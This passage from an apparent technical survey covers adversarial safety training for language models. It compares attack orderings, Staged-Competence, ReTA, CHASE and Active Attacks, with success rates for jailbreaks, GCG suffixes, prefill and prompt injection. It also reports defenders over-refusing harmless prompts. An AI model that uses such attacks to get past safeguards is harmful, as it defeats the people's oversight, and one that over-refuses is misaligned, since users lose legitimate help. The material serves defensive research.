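A separate share for harmless queries also has to be the right size. The Llama-3 defender that fell to 65 per cent on harmless queries had this term, but with α_u unchanged from the base method. Reweighting strengthens the attack loss, so the old value may no longer balance it. A developer could set a limit on refusals of harmless prompts and raise α_u whenever the defender exceeds it. Measuring the refusal rate for this purpose takes more than 40 queries, because a defender that refuses 5 per cent of harmless requests would still answer all 40 about 13 per cent of the time.

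## Ordering attacks from easy to hard

Mixture weights determine how often the defender trains on each kind of attack, but not when. A developer who wants equal shares of easy and hard attacks can mix them in every batch or run all the easy ones first. Both schedules use each attack the same number of times, but they can produce different defenders.

### Why order matters when the weights are equal

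Suppose a defender has a single parameter that starts at 0.5. Each step on an easy attack moves it a tenth of the way towards 0, and each step on a hard attack moves it a tenth of the way towards 1. After 20 steps of each kind, the parameter ends at 0.89 if the easy attacks come first, 0.11 if the hard ones come first, and about 0.53 if they alternate. The most recent attacks affect the result most because later steps partly undo earlier ones.

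The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Many training recipes lower it over time. If each of the last 20 steps covers only a hundredth of the distance, the parameter ends at 0.23 with the easy attacks first and 0.77 with the hard ones first, so the attacks that come first now count most.

The preferred order can reverse in the same way in real training. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs in which models first learned from general web text and then received a fixed amount of more specialised text, usually mathematics. Mixing the mathematics in early gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end when the learning rate fell throughout the second phase, but saving it worked better when the learning rate stayed constant. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the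 timing, keeping the learning rate high after the new text arrived and lowering it only over the last 10 to 40 per cent of the period that used that text worked best.

A developer who saves the hardest attacks for the end while the learning rate falls to zero will train on them with the smallest steps. Fine-tuning on a few thousand attacks is very different from training on billions of words, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But if two orders are compared under a single learning-rate schedule, any difference in results may be due as much to the schedule as to the orders.

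*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured how well finished models retained the data from each point in training, using their loss on that data. Selected data worked best when placed where this loss was lowest. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separated the effect of order from that of selection by taking the data that three easy-to-hard runs had used up to their best point, shuffling it and training again. Training on the shuffled data beat random sampling from the full dataset, so leaving out the hardest text helped, but training on the same data in easy-to-hard order did better still.

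### The case for starting easy, and the case against

Under GRPO, the defender learns nothing from an attack that always works, but training on easier attacks first can make the hard attack fail some of the time. If its success rate falls from 100 to 90 per cent, a group of eight responses has a 57 per cent chance of containing at least one safe response, and the defender can begin to learn from the attack directly. This argument depends on resistance to the easy attacks carrying over to the hard one. It is much weaker for supervised fine-tuning, where the training data supplies a safe response from the first step.

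Another reason to start with easy examples is that mislabelled and ambiguous ones tend to have high difficulty scores, so the defender learns from cleaner examples first.

The main drawback of this ordering is the time spent training on attacks that the defender already resists. If it resists the easiest third of the pool before training starts, a schedule with three equal stages wastes most of the first stage. The defender may also lose its resistance to the easy attacks once training moves on to harder ones.

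A developer who keeps updating learnability weights gets a roughly easy-to-hard order without planning one. Attacks that succeed 95 per cent of the time have little weight at first, and they gain weight if training on other attacks makes them less successful. A planned order is more useful when the developer can measure difficulty only once.

### Curricula for image classifiers

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) raised the strength of the attack in stages. The classifier trained first on ordinary images, then on images attacked with one step of PGD, then two, and so on up to seven. It moved to the next stage when its accuracy against every strength so far had stopped improving for ten passes through the data.

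The curriculum alone did not improve robustness. On CIFAR-10, one network trained this way correctly classified 41.1 per cent of images under every attack tried, compared with 45.4 per cent after plain adversarial training. On a dataset of house numbers, accuracy against six-step attacks reached almost 100 per cent but fell below 10 per cent two lessons later. To stop this forgetting, Cai and colleagues mixed attacks of all the earlier strengths into each batch. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against attacks of up to seven steps from 67.5 to 73.4 per cent, but accuracy against stronger attacks was only 2.9 per cent.

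The full method also rounds every pixel to one of 16 values before classification. It reached 65.9 per cent on this network and 69.3 per cent on another, which is the paper's main result for CIFAR-10. Rounding barely helped plain adversarial training, so the curriculum did contribute something when combined with it. However, rounding can also cause gradient masking, which may account for some of the gain.

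Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced friendly adversarial training in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. The method stops PGD as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong, or a few steps later. Early in training, one or two steps may be enough. As the classifier improves, PGD needs more steps to succeed, so the attacks become stronger without a planned schedule. Dynamic training, by contrast, requires the developer to decide how well optimised the attacks must be at each stage.

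On a large network, friendly training reached 89.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary images and 46.1 per cent under a 20-step attack. Plain adversarial training reached 87.3 and 45.8 per cent, and curriculum adversarial training reached 77.4 and 46.1 per cent. These results used the same limit on pixel changes in training and testing, and friendly training's advantage was almost entirely on ordinary images. Doubling the limit during training raised its accuracy under attack to 49.9 per cent but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images to 87.0 per cent.

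The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that curricula of this kind improve accuracy on ordinary images and shorten training. In this comparison, however, curriculum adversarial training clearly did not improve accuracy on ordinary images.

For language models, the friendly approach would end a search at the first successful attack instead of keeping the best of 240 attempts. This would save many queries early in training, when attacks succeed quickly.

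### Staged-Competence

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports the most detailed test of an easy-to-hard order in safety training. Its method, Staged-Competence, reorders the examples in DPO and updates the reference model during training. Each example is a harmful prompt paired with a safe and an unsafe response.

Clean pairs were scarce in the two public datasets that Kumar and colleagues used. In one, 82 per cent of the preferred responses were unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two responses was safer. In the other, 87 per cent of the rejected responses were safe, because annotators had judged helpfulness. The team used a judge model to filter 92,840 pairs down to 10,931. Without this filtering, many of the "hard" pairs could simply have been wrong.

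To measure difficulty, the untrained model writes one response ŷ to each prompt. A small separate model turns that response, the safe response y⁺ and the unsafe response y⁻ into embeddings e. The preference alignment margin is the difference between two cosine similarities:

$$m_i=\cos\bigl(e_{\hat y_i},e_{y_i^+}\bigr)-\cos\bigl(e_{\hat y_i},e_{y_i^-}\bigr).$$

If the model's response has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the pair counts as easy. With similarities of 0.4 and 0.7, the margin is −0.3 and the pair counts as hard. This similarity margin differs from the DPO margin, which compares probabilities. The similarity margin is noisy because it depends on a single sampled response and on wording as well as safety.

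The method sorts all the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest and divides them into three equal buckets, one for each stage of training. Within a stage, the defender does not see the whole bucket at once. At step t of T, it trains on pairs drawn from the easiest fraction c(t) of the bucket, where

$$c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2},\qquad c_0=0.01.$$

A quarter of the way through a stage, c = √(0.9999 × 0.25 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.50, so half the bucket is available. The fraction reaches 0.71 at the halfway point and 1 at the end. For the Llama model, each bucket held 2,457 pairs and each stage lasted about 384 steps, so half the pairs were available by step 96. This competence schedule comes from machine translation. The square root makes the pool grow at a rate inversely proportional to its size, which gives the model more time to learn the harder examples as they are added.

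After each stage, the current defender becomes the new reference model, which resets the DPO margin of every pair to zero. If training on other pairs had already raised a pair's margin to 3, the factor on its gradient returns from about 0.05 to 0.5. The next bucket therefore produces strong updates even if the defender already handles many of its pairs. But the loss no longer keeps the defender close to its original behaviour, so changes can build up over the stages.

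### Results of Staged-Competence

Kumar and colleagues started from Llama, Qwen and Yi models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training other developers had removed. They trained each model with three random seeds and tested it on three benchmarks of harmful requests that were not in the training data. The average harmful response rate was 23.5 per cent after standard DPO and 9.9 per cent after Staged-Competence. Across five jailbreak attacks, the average success rate fell from 37.4 to 20.9 per cent. Three of those attacks optimised their prompts against each model after training, so the improvement was not limited to stored attacks.

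The other training methods help separate the effects of order, gradual sampling and reference updates. Sequential uses a fixed easy-to-hard order in a single stage. Sqrt-Competence also uses one stage, but applies the growing pool to the whole dataset. Curri-DPO uses the three buckets and updates the reference model between them, but shuffles the pairs within each bucket. The original version of Curri-DPO, for general helpfulness, ranked four responses to each prompt and treated pairs with a smaller quality gap as harder. This gave no way to compare difficulty across prompts.

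The table averages results over the three models. A prefill attack makes the defender continue from the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. The GCG suffixes came from the original versions of the models.

| Training | Harmful responses on outside benchmarks | Prefill success | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 86.3% | 67.8% |
| Standard DPO | 23.5% | 45.3% | 23.9% |
| Sequential | 19.3% | 40.8% | 18.9% |
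| Curri-DPO | 19.1% | 34.9% | 19.4% |
| Sqrt-Competence | 13.9% | 33.2% | 14.6% |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9% | 22.6% | 8.8% |

Order alone reduced harmful responses by about 4 points. The effect was fairly clear on Llama, where the rate fell from 22.2 to 16.5 per cent, but the drop of 3.7 points on Qwen was within the variation between seeds. Gradual sampling reduced the average by nearly 10 points, although two thirds of that came from Qwen. Adding stages and reference updates to gradual sampling lowered it by another 4 points, about the same as Curri-DPO's gain over standard DPO. Curri-DPO also trains on the buckets from easy to hard, so its gain may not come from the reference updates alone.

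Gradual sampling changes the weights as well as the order. Suppose a pair has difficulty d, with 0 for the easiest in the pool and 1 for the hardest. It becomes available when t/T reaches about d², and its chance of selection after that is proportional to 1/c(t). If u stands for t/T and batches come uniformly from the open pool, the pair's total exposure relative to ordinary sampling is

$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{du}{\sqrt u}=2(1-d).$$

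Under Sqrt-Competence, the easiest pair appears twice as often as it would under ordinary sampling, and the hardest almost never appears. The easiest half of the data gets 75 per cent of the training, and the hardest tenth gets 1 per cent. Staged-Competence gives that hardest tenth about 3 per cent, because every bucket has its own stage. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from training less on the hardest pairs, regardless of when they appeared. An experiment could test this by showing each pair as many times as before but shuffling the order. Kumar and colleagues did not run that control, or one with the order reversed.

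The improvement does not seem to come from blanket refusal, because under either method the models refused at most 1.6 per cent of requests on a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Staged-Competence lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.9 to 3.0 points. The Yi model needed fewer passes through the data, because the full number slightly degraded its responses.

The gain depended heavily on the model and the dataset. On a separate dataset of 45,175 pairs, Staged-Competence cut Qwen's harmful response rate from 58.5 to 23.2 per cent, but Llama's only from 72.2 to 65.6 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run.

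### Limits for scheduling attacks

Kumar and colleagues scored difficulty once, before training. By the third stage, the defender may have learned to handle many, but not all, of the pairs that looked hardest at the start. Scoring the remaining pairs again between stages would take one new response per prompt, which is little work compared with training.

The training data also contained harmful prompts sorted by difficulty rather than by attack family. The jailbreak results show that a defender trained this way resisted attacks better, but they don't show whether role-play should come before optimised suffixes, or whether a developer should order whole families at all. A family can contain both easy and hard attacks, so a strict family order would needlessly delay the easy attacks in families placed later.

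Most developers will start with a model that already has safety training. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on the ordinary versions of their three models, the average harmful response rate was 2.1 per cent with standard DPO and 1.3 per cent with Staged-Competence. The largest change was from 6.7 to 3.8 per cent. They ran each combination only once and did not report jailbreak results for these models, so the benefit against attacks that still work is unknown.

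### Reversed and random orders

Researchers in other fields have run the missing controls. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They started each run with part of the data and added the rest over time, from easy to hard, from hard to easy or in random order. Across 180 schedules for adding the data, none of the three orders significantly improved on ordinary training with all the data. Random order did as well as the other two, so any small benefit seemed to come from adding the data gradually.

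Wu and colleagues found two exceptions. Easy-to-hard order helped when they cut training from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or fewer, and when some of the labels were wrong. Both conditions are plausible in adversarial training, where generating attacks takes a lot of compute and the safety labels often come from a judge model.

Results with language models are mixed. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained six models on synthetic arithmetic and logic problems, using both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. With the number of updates fixed, neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy order consistently beat random order. On the longest chains of arithmetic, for example, a small Llama model scored 28 per cent after training in easy-to-hard order and 27 per cent after training in random order. The difficulty levels were exact, so poor measurement is unlikely to explain the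 null result.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, reordered 20,000 mathematics problems for supervised fine-tuning and found that the order could substantially raise or lower scores. When they sorted problems by the number of reasoning steps, a Llama model scored 60.4 per cent on one benchmark with easy problems first, 70.9 per cent with hard ones first and 62.5 per cent in random order. On a harder benchmark, a Gemma model scored 25.8 per cent with easy problems first, 19.5 per cent with hard ones first and 21.7 per cent in random order. By contrast, *Ladders of Thought* (2026) reports that on reasoning tasks, easy-to-hard order beat random order, hard-to-easy did worst, and an order that adapted to the model did best.

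*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier study of preference training in which sorting examples by prompt length or attention score brought no clear benefit. The paper's own experiments suggest that an easy-to-hard order can help if the difficulty score is reliable.

*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) offers an explanation for some of the disagreement. Ding and Ye compared strict easy-to-hard order, random order, and a mixture in which half of each stage's examples came from all difficulty levels. Every method used the same amount of training data. The table gives the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the last column shows a method that adjusts the mixture during training.

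| Task | Easy to hard | Half mixed | Random | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 23.1% |
| Mathematics | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 42.8% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 61.9% |

They explain the pattern by how much training on the hardest examples still helps with the easier ones. If g_i and g_j are the average gradients on difficulty levels i and j, the relative transfer from j to i is

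$$\text{Re}(i,j)=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{g_i\cdot g_i}.$$

Suppose the gradient on easy examples is (2, 0) and the gradient on hard ones is (1, 3). The relative transfer is 2/4 = 0.5, so a step on hard examples lowers the easy loss half as much as a step on easy ones would. As with the plain gradient product, a negative value means that a step on hard examples raises the easy loss.

In Sudoku, transfer from hard to easy puzzles stayed strong, so the model could move to harder puzzles without losing much skill on easier ones. Transfer was weaker in the other two tasks, where a strict order let earlier skills decline. The adjusted method spends more time on the current level when transfer is strong and, when it is weak, returns to the levels that benefit least from the current training. Ding and Ye tested this on only a few tasks, and their measure predicts the effect of a single small step, but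 a developer can check it before choosing an order.

The developer can train a copy of the defender on the hard attacks for a few hundred steps and then retest it on the easy ones. If the easy attacks succeed more often, the later stages should still include some of them. If their success rate stays low, the developer can safely use more of each batch for the hard attacks, at least until the next test.

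## Attacks that succeed almost every time

Adding hard attacks late in training helps only if the defender sometimes resists them by then. A schedule based on learnability gives almost no weight to an attack that still succeeds 98 per cent of the time, although a real attacker would try it first. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training stalls when the number of responses per prompt, multiplied by the fraction that are good, is far below 1 on most prompts. If the defender resists an attack 2 per cent of the time, eight responses give a product of 0.16.

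The same thing often happens in mathematics. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model, given 32 attempts at each problem in one training set, solved fewer than half of them.

### Finding out why the attack always works

Four problems can make a model fail an attack example every time, and more training on the attack fixes only one of them. The easiest to rule out is that the model cannot do the task even without the attack, which the developer can check by removing the attack and running the task again. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two undefended models completed only 61.9 and 48.5 per cent of 97 agent tasks that contained no injections. If a defender is rewarded only when it both ignores the injection and finishes the task, it will fail many of the tasks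 that these models did not complete, however well it recognises injections. Those tasks belong in ordinary skills training.

A length limit can also make a task look impossible. Qu and colleagues allowed responses of up to 32,000 tokens when they measured difficulty, because shorter limits made easy problems look hard. For a jailbreak, the equivalent check is to send the harmful request without its disguise. If the defender refuses the plain request, it can produce the safe response.

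The grader may also be wrong. The developer can test it on a few clearly safe and clearly unsafe responses from each attack family. He et al. warn that a safety-trained model may refuse to grade an attack's progress and return zero every time. Formatting can also cause false failures. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a model that classified prompts by safety left out a reasoning block that the reward software required, so it earned almost no reward for several passes through the data.

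If the grader works, the instruction may be ambiguous. To check, several people should label the same responses independently. Markasserithodi and colleagues had three people score how fully 100 responses met the request. Agreement between pairs of raters was 0.47 to 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet their judge model's scores correlated at 0.84 with the human average. So a judge can match average opinion well even when people disagree about individual cases. If people can't agree on what the defender should have done, the example needs rewriting or removing. RHO-LOSS can find some of these examples automatically.

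An attack that passes these checks is probably hard but learnable, and the developer can confirm this by giving the defender some help. Qu and colleagues supply the opening of a human-written solution and look for the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once. For a prompt injection, the help could be the first correct action. For a jailbreak, a hint that states the disguised request is more informative than an opening refusal, which most models will continue. If the defender declines after the hint, it is able to refuse the request but had not recognised it.

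### Demonstrations before reinforcement learning

The first remedy to try is supervised fine-tuning on safe responses, which works even if the defender has never resisted the attack. It only has to make resistance common enough for reinforcement learning to work. Raising the rate of resistance from 2 to 20 per cent, for example, raises the chance that a group of eight responses contains a safe one from 15 to 83 per cent. *SAVeR²* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with and without this fine-tuning beforehand on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and rewards were higher with it at all three checkpoints.

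The warm-up should be short. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, collected about 3,600 reasoned answers to 1,000 harmful prompts from a larger model. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these for three passes at a low learning rate, then trained it with reinforcement learning (GRPO). Doubling the passes and roughly tripling the learning rate made the model's responses less varied, so reinforcement learning had a narrower range of responses to select from. The final models had a worse balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests.

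Qu and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. Their model memorised the human solutions when it was fine-tuned on them for a long time, but if fine-tuning stopped early, it couldn't write reliably in either its own style or the human one. The model in *Paved with True Intents* left out the reasoning block because it kept copying the format of its earlier supervised training, though it eventually recovered. Demonstrations should therefore use the format that reinforcement learning will require and, if possible, the defender's own style.

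Supervised training alone is less dependable. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that the safety benefits of supervised training vary greatly between datasets and that it often reduces reasoning ability. Kim and colleagues continued training from the same warm-up with either more supervised training or GRPO, matching prompts and compute. Among responses with a properly finished reasoning section, the GRPO model resisted 94 per cent of PAIR attacks and the supervised model resisted 73 per cent.

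### ReTA: demonstrations that finish the user's task

For prompt injections, demonstrations have to show the defender completing the user's task, or the defender may learn to stop working whenever it sees an injection. He et al. designed their method, ReTA, to avoid this. They ran six simple injection templates against the undefended model and kept only the runs in which both the injected task and the user's task succeeded. A refusal in these cases would therefore abandon a user task that the model can do.

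The undefended model then rewrote each run to complete the user's task and ignore the injection. Before each action in the rewrite, it had to identify any text meant to redirect the agent and explain why the action followed from the user's request alone. Fine-tuning used 2,000 of these rewritten runs.

The next stage was reinforcement learning on injections that a trained attacker had used successfully against the undefended model. The defender earned separate rewards for resisting the injection, completing the user's task and reasoning well. The reasoning reward counted half as much as each of the others. The method compares responses on each reward separately before combining the results. If every response to an attack is unsafe, differences in the other two rewards still update the model, but they do not directly teach it to resist.

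The table compares ReTA with Meta-SecAlign, the preference-trained defence built from templates. The first two columns are averages over six attacks that adapt to the defender.

| Model and defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, none | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen 4B, Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen 4B, ReTA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
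| Llama 8B, none | 14.2% | 47.1% | 48.5% |
| Llama 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 5.0% | 47.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 8B, ReTA | 3.8% | 49.2% | 45.4% |

Each average covers 240 runs, with 40 vulnerable cases for each attack. On Qwen, attackers succeeded in 7 runs against ReTA and 30 against Meta-SecAlign, but ReTA completed the user's task in 32 fewer runs. On Llama, the two defenses differ by only three successful attacks.

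He and colleagues also trained Qwen with partial versions of their method and tested the resulting models with a genetic search, the strongest of the six attacks. The search succeeded 50 per cent of the time after reinforcement learning on the simple templates alone. Training on the attacker's more varied injections reduced this to 17.5 per cent, and adding the reasoning and the separate rewards reduced it to 7.5 per cent. In a separate supervised experiment, adding reasoning to the demonstrations cut the success rate of unfamiliar fixed injections from 19.6 to 4.2 per cent and raised task completion without attacks from 49.5 to 54.6 per cent.

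The ReTA experiments did not test a version without the warm-up or with differently chosen warm-up examples, so they don't show the value of keeping only runs where both tasks succeeded. The six attack templates were also weak, succeeding 6 to 17 per cent of the time against the undefended model. ReTA's warm-up is a sensible design for attacks that almost always succeed, but these experiments did not test it on such attacks.

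### CHASE: reinforcement learning before demonstrations

CHASE uses the opposite order. Markasserithodi and colleagues start with GRPO on the two layers of about 800 prompts described earlier, which are plain harmful requests and bypasses (rewritten requests that got past the defender). Training on the first layer can only improve the quality of the refusals, while on the second the defender has to start refusing. A compliant answer scores 0 and a refusal scores 0.55 plus up to 0.45 for quality, so even a curt refusal scores well above compliance.

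Refusals on the bypasses rose from zero to 48 per cent, possibly because the defender already refused occasionally, which gave training something to reinforce. A measured rate of zero can miss rare refusals. If the true rate had been 2 per cent, about 11 per cent of groups of six would have contained at least one refusal, or roughly 180 groups over two passes through the 800 bypasses. Practice on the plain requests may also have carried over to the bypasses.

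Supervised fine-tuning then made the refusals more consistent. The training data contained equal parts of refusals of jailbreaks, refusals of plain harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless requests. To test whether the choice of attacks mattered, Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated both stages with PAIR prompts instead of prompts from their own attacker. The table gives the average harmfulness of answers on two benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

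| Test attack | Undefended | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on CHASE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Persuasive rewordings | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Training on CHASE's attacks gave broader protection, but training on PAIR worked far better against PAIR. A developer who knows of an attack that nearly always works should therefore include it in training instead of relying on training against other attacks to protect against it.

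The experiment does not show whether GRPO was necessary, because it did not test the supervised stage without it. That test was possible, since another model wrote refusals wherever the defender produced none. The finished defender answered only 44.4 per cent of 250 harmless prompts designed to look unsafe, and a set of handwritten jailbreaks still worked 27.8 per cent of the time.

### Weaker versions of the same attack

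If demonstrations are not enough, the developer can add versions of the attack that the defender sometimes resists. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths through a branching network. The model never solved networks with ten branches of ten steps, even after training with ordinary reinforcement learning or any of three methods designed for sparse rewards. When half the training examples were easier networks, with five branches of five steps, accuracy on the larger ones reached about 85 per cent.

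Training on easier networks with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to try two branches and stop, which fails on a network with ten. Mixing all the available sizes worked, so Prakash and Buvanesh did not need to know the right difficulty in advance.

Qu and colleagues got a worse result on mathematics. Adding easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model eventually solved fewer hard problems than when it trained on them alone. In a test with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem helped slightly, while an unrelated one slowed learning considerably. The results probably differ because the five-branch networks require the same search method as the ten-branch ones.

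A weaker attack should therefore keep the technique that makes the original hard to resist. If an attack combines role-play with a cipher, a version with a simpler cipher is probably more useful than one with no cipher, which the defender could resist just by spotting harmful words. A gradual schedule can then introduce the stronger versions.

Hints also make an attack easier to resist. *MENTOR* (2026) adds them only to problems where every attempt has failed. Qu and colleagues trained on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted problems, which let their model solve 10 per cent more of the hard training problems. When they told the model not to restate the hint, it did better on hinted problems but worse on unhinted ones. A developer who uses hints should therefore measure how well the model resists attacks without them.

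### The cost of more attempts

The developer can also keep sampling until a safe response appears. If the attack succeeds at rate *a* and attempts are independent, the number *n* needed for a 90 per cent chance of at least one safe response satisfies

$$1-a^n\ge 0.9,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln a}.$$

If the model resists 2 per cent of attempts, *a* is 0.98 and *n* is 114. At 10 per cent, *n* falls to 22 attempts, and at 0.1 per cent it rises to 2,302.

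At the 2 per cent rate, a developer who stops at the first safe response needs 50 attempts on average, so a demonstration saves time only if it can be written faster than 50 attempts can be run. In the tests by He and colleagues, the undefended Qwen model took about 4 seconds per banking task. Fifty attempts would therefore take a little over three minutes, and 114 would take less than eight. A person would probably need longer to write out a complete safe run, so sampling is the better choice unless a model can write the demonstration. At a 0.1 per cent rate, the average search takes over an hour, and a person may well be faster.

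A hint can reduce the number of attempts needed. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of attempts, guidance raises the chance of finding a successful response exactly when a guided attempt is more likely to succeed than an unguided one. If a hint raises the rate of resistance from 2 to 30 per cent, seven attempts are enough for the same 90 per cent chance.

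Putting all 114 attempts into one GRPO group would use them poorly. A single safe response among 113 unsafe ones would have an advantage of about 10.6, so one lucky answer would affect the update very strongly. When Qu and colleagues allowed larger updates towards rare successes, the model's output became more random but it solved no more problems. Saving the rare safe responses to use as demonstrations is safer.

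### Graded rewards and preference pairs

Graded rewards can distinguish between responses that would all fail a pass-or-fail test. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) makes the defender continue from a harmful opening and increases the penalty with every harmful token until the response turns safe. A response that stops after two harmful sentences therefore scores higher than one that gives complete instructions. CHASE's reward doesn't make this distinction, because every answer that complies earns zero.

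GRPO can exaggerate small differences in these scores. Suppose four of eight harmful responses score 0.05 and the other four score 0.07. The advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the responses were completely safe. If the difference is only grader noise, GRPO trains the defender on it as strongly as on a real difference in safety. *VeriGate* (2026) limits this risk by using graded feedback on individual steps only when the pass-or-fail rewards are uninformative.

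Graded feedback can also reward the wrong behaviour. He and colleagues kept their outcome rewards pass-or-fail because partial credit could reward a defender for describing an injection while carrying it out. Some of ReTA's remaining failures took that form, and they suggest checking whether each action follows from the reasoning before it. Prakash and Buvanesh gave credit for intermediate steps, using a stronger model to judge progress, but the trained model often ended up repeating characters or words.

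Training on preference pairs does not require the model to produce a safe response itself. An attack that always works yields plenty of unsafe responses, and the developer can pair each one with a written safe response. DPO initially gives every pair the same weight, whatever the attack's success rate. However, DPO can widen the margin between the two responses by making the unsafe one less likely without making the safe one more likely. Adding a supervised loss on the safe response helps to prevent this.

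Kim and colleagues tested a version of DPO with that extra loss, and it balanced safety and helpfulness less well than GRPO with the same prompts and a similar amount of computation. They did not separately test attacks that always work, which would have given GRPO little to learn from. A developer could train on preference pairs until the defender resists about one attempt in ten, then switch to reinforcement learning.

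## Training attacker and defender together and replaying old attacks

The schedules described so far all require a developer to choose a rule for what the defender trains on next. If an attacker model trains alongside the defender, the rewards alone can determine the order. Once the defender resists an attack, the attacker no longer gets a reward for it. The attacker then produces more of the attacks that still work, and these become the defender's next training examples.

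### How the attacker's reward sets the order

Attack patterns A and B from the earlier discussion of diversity collapse succeed 62 and 52 per cent of the time. The attacker drifts towards A until, say, 90 per cent of its output follows that pattern, so the defender trains mostly on A. If this cuts A's success rate to 20 per cent and leaves B's at 52, the average over all the attacker's output is about 23 per cent. Under GRPO, attacks of pattern B then have an average advantage of about +0.68 and those of pattern A about −0.08, so the next updates shift the mixture from A towards B without anyone setting the weights.

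The attacker maximises *a* rather than *a*(1−*a*), so this automatic schedule resembles the worst-family rule. Both favour attacks that a defender cannot yet learn from under GRPO. One remedy, used in *AgentSafeEvo*, is to weight the attacker's updates by the variance of the defender's rewards.

Errors in the grader cause more trouble, because the defender cannot remove them by behaving better. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules. In one case, the system message banned Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese text as a violation. The defender could stop that attack only by declining to write Chinese, so it would learn to over-refuse.

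The attacker's reward also has to specify which kinds of failure count. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, point out that an attacker rewarded for any bad response can succeed by making the defender write gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker scores well on a harmful request only if the defender complies, and on a harmless one only if the defender declines. AdvGame updates both models on every batch, whereas *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) freezes one model while the other trains for several steps.

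### Active Attacks

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, let the two models take turns in a few long rounds. Their attacker has 1.5 billion parameters and writes prompts from scratch. Its reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the defender's response is harmful, and it trains as a GFlowNet, which samples attacks in proportion to their reward. Each round has three steps:

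1. The attacker trains against the current defender, and the program saves every prompt whose reward passes a threshold.
2. The defender writes a refusal to each saved prompt, under an explicit instruction to refuse, and then trains on these refusals by supervised fine-tuning.
3. The attacker goes back to its original parameters, and the program clears the store of past attempts that the attacker learns from.

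Resetting the attacker saves time because a specialised attacker changes slowly. If 99 per cent of its output follows one pattern and each update divides the odds of that pattern by 1.2, the pattern takes about 25 updates to fall to half of the output. A fresh attacker starts with its original variety of prompts, and the easiest ones no longer work.

Saved prompts accumulate over the rounds, so each round of tuning covers old prompts as well as new ones. The final training set also pools prompts from every round. A set taken only from the last attacker would consist mostly of prompts the defender had not yet learned to refuse. Five rounds were enough, since the variety of the prompts levelled off after that.

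Yun and colleagues used 1,024 prompts from each attack method to train four defenders of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, then tested each defender on prompts from all the methods. The average defence rate, the share of prompts that drew no harmful response, was 99.71 per cent with Active Attacks and 91.00 per cent with the GFlowNet alone. It was 82.86 per cent for an attacker with a novelty bonus and 39.59 per cent with no safety tuning. The reinforcement learning methods all used the same number of reward queries. On the smallest defender, the periodic tuning added 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours.

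A comparison suggests that the extra rounds found new weaknesses. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28 per cent of the time against a defender trained on the plain GFlowNet's prompts, while the plain GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07 per cent of the time against a defender trained on prompts from Active Attacks. Yun and colleagues also used Active Attacks prompts found against the 1.5-billion-parameter defender to train nine larger models, which then had defence rates of 97.5 to 99.4 per cent. With the plain GFlowNet's prompts, the rates ranged from 56.2 to 99.7 per cent.

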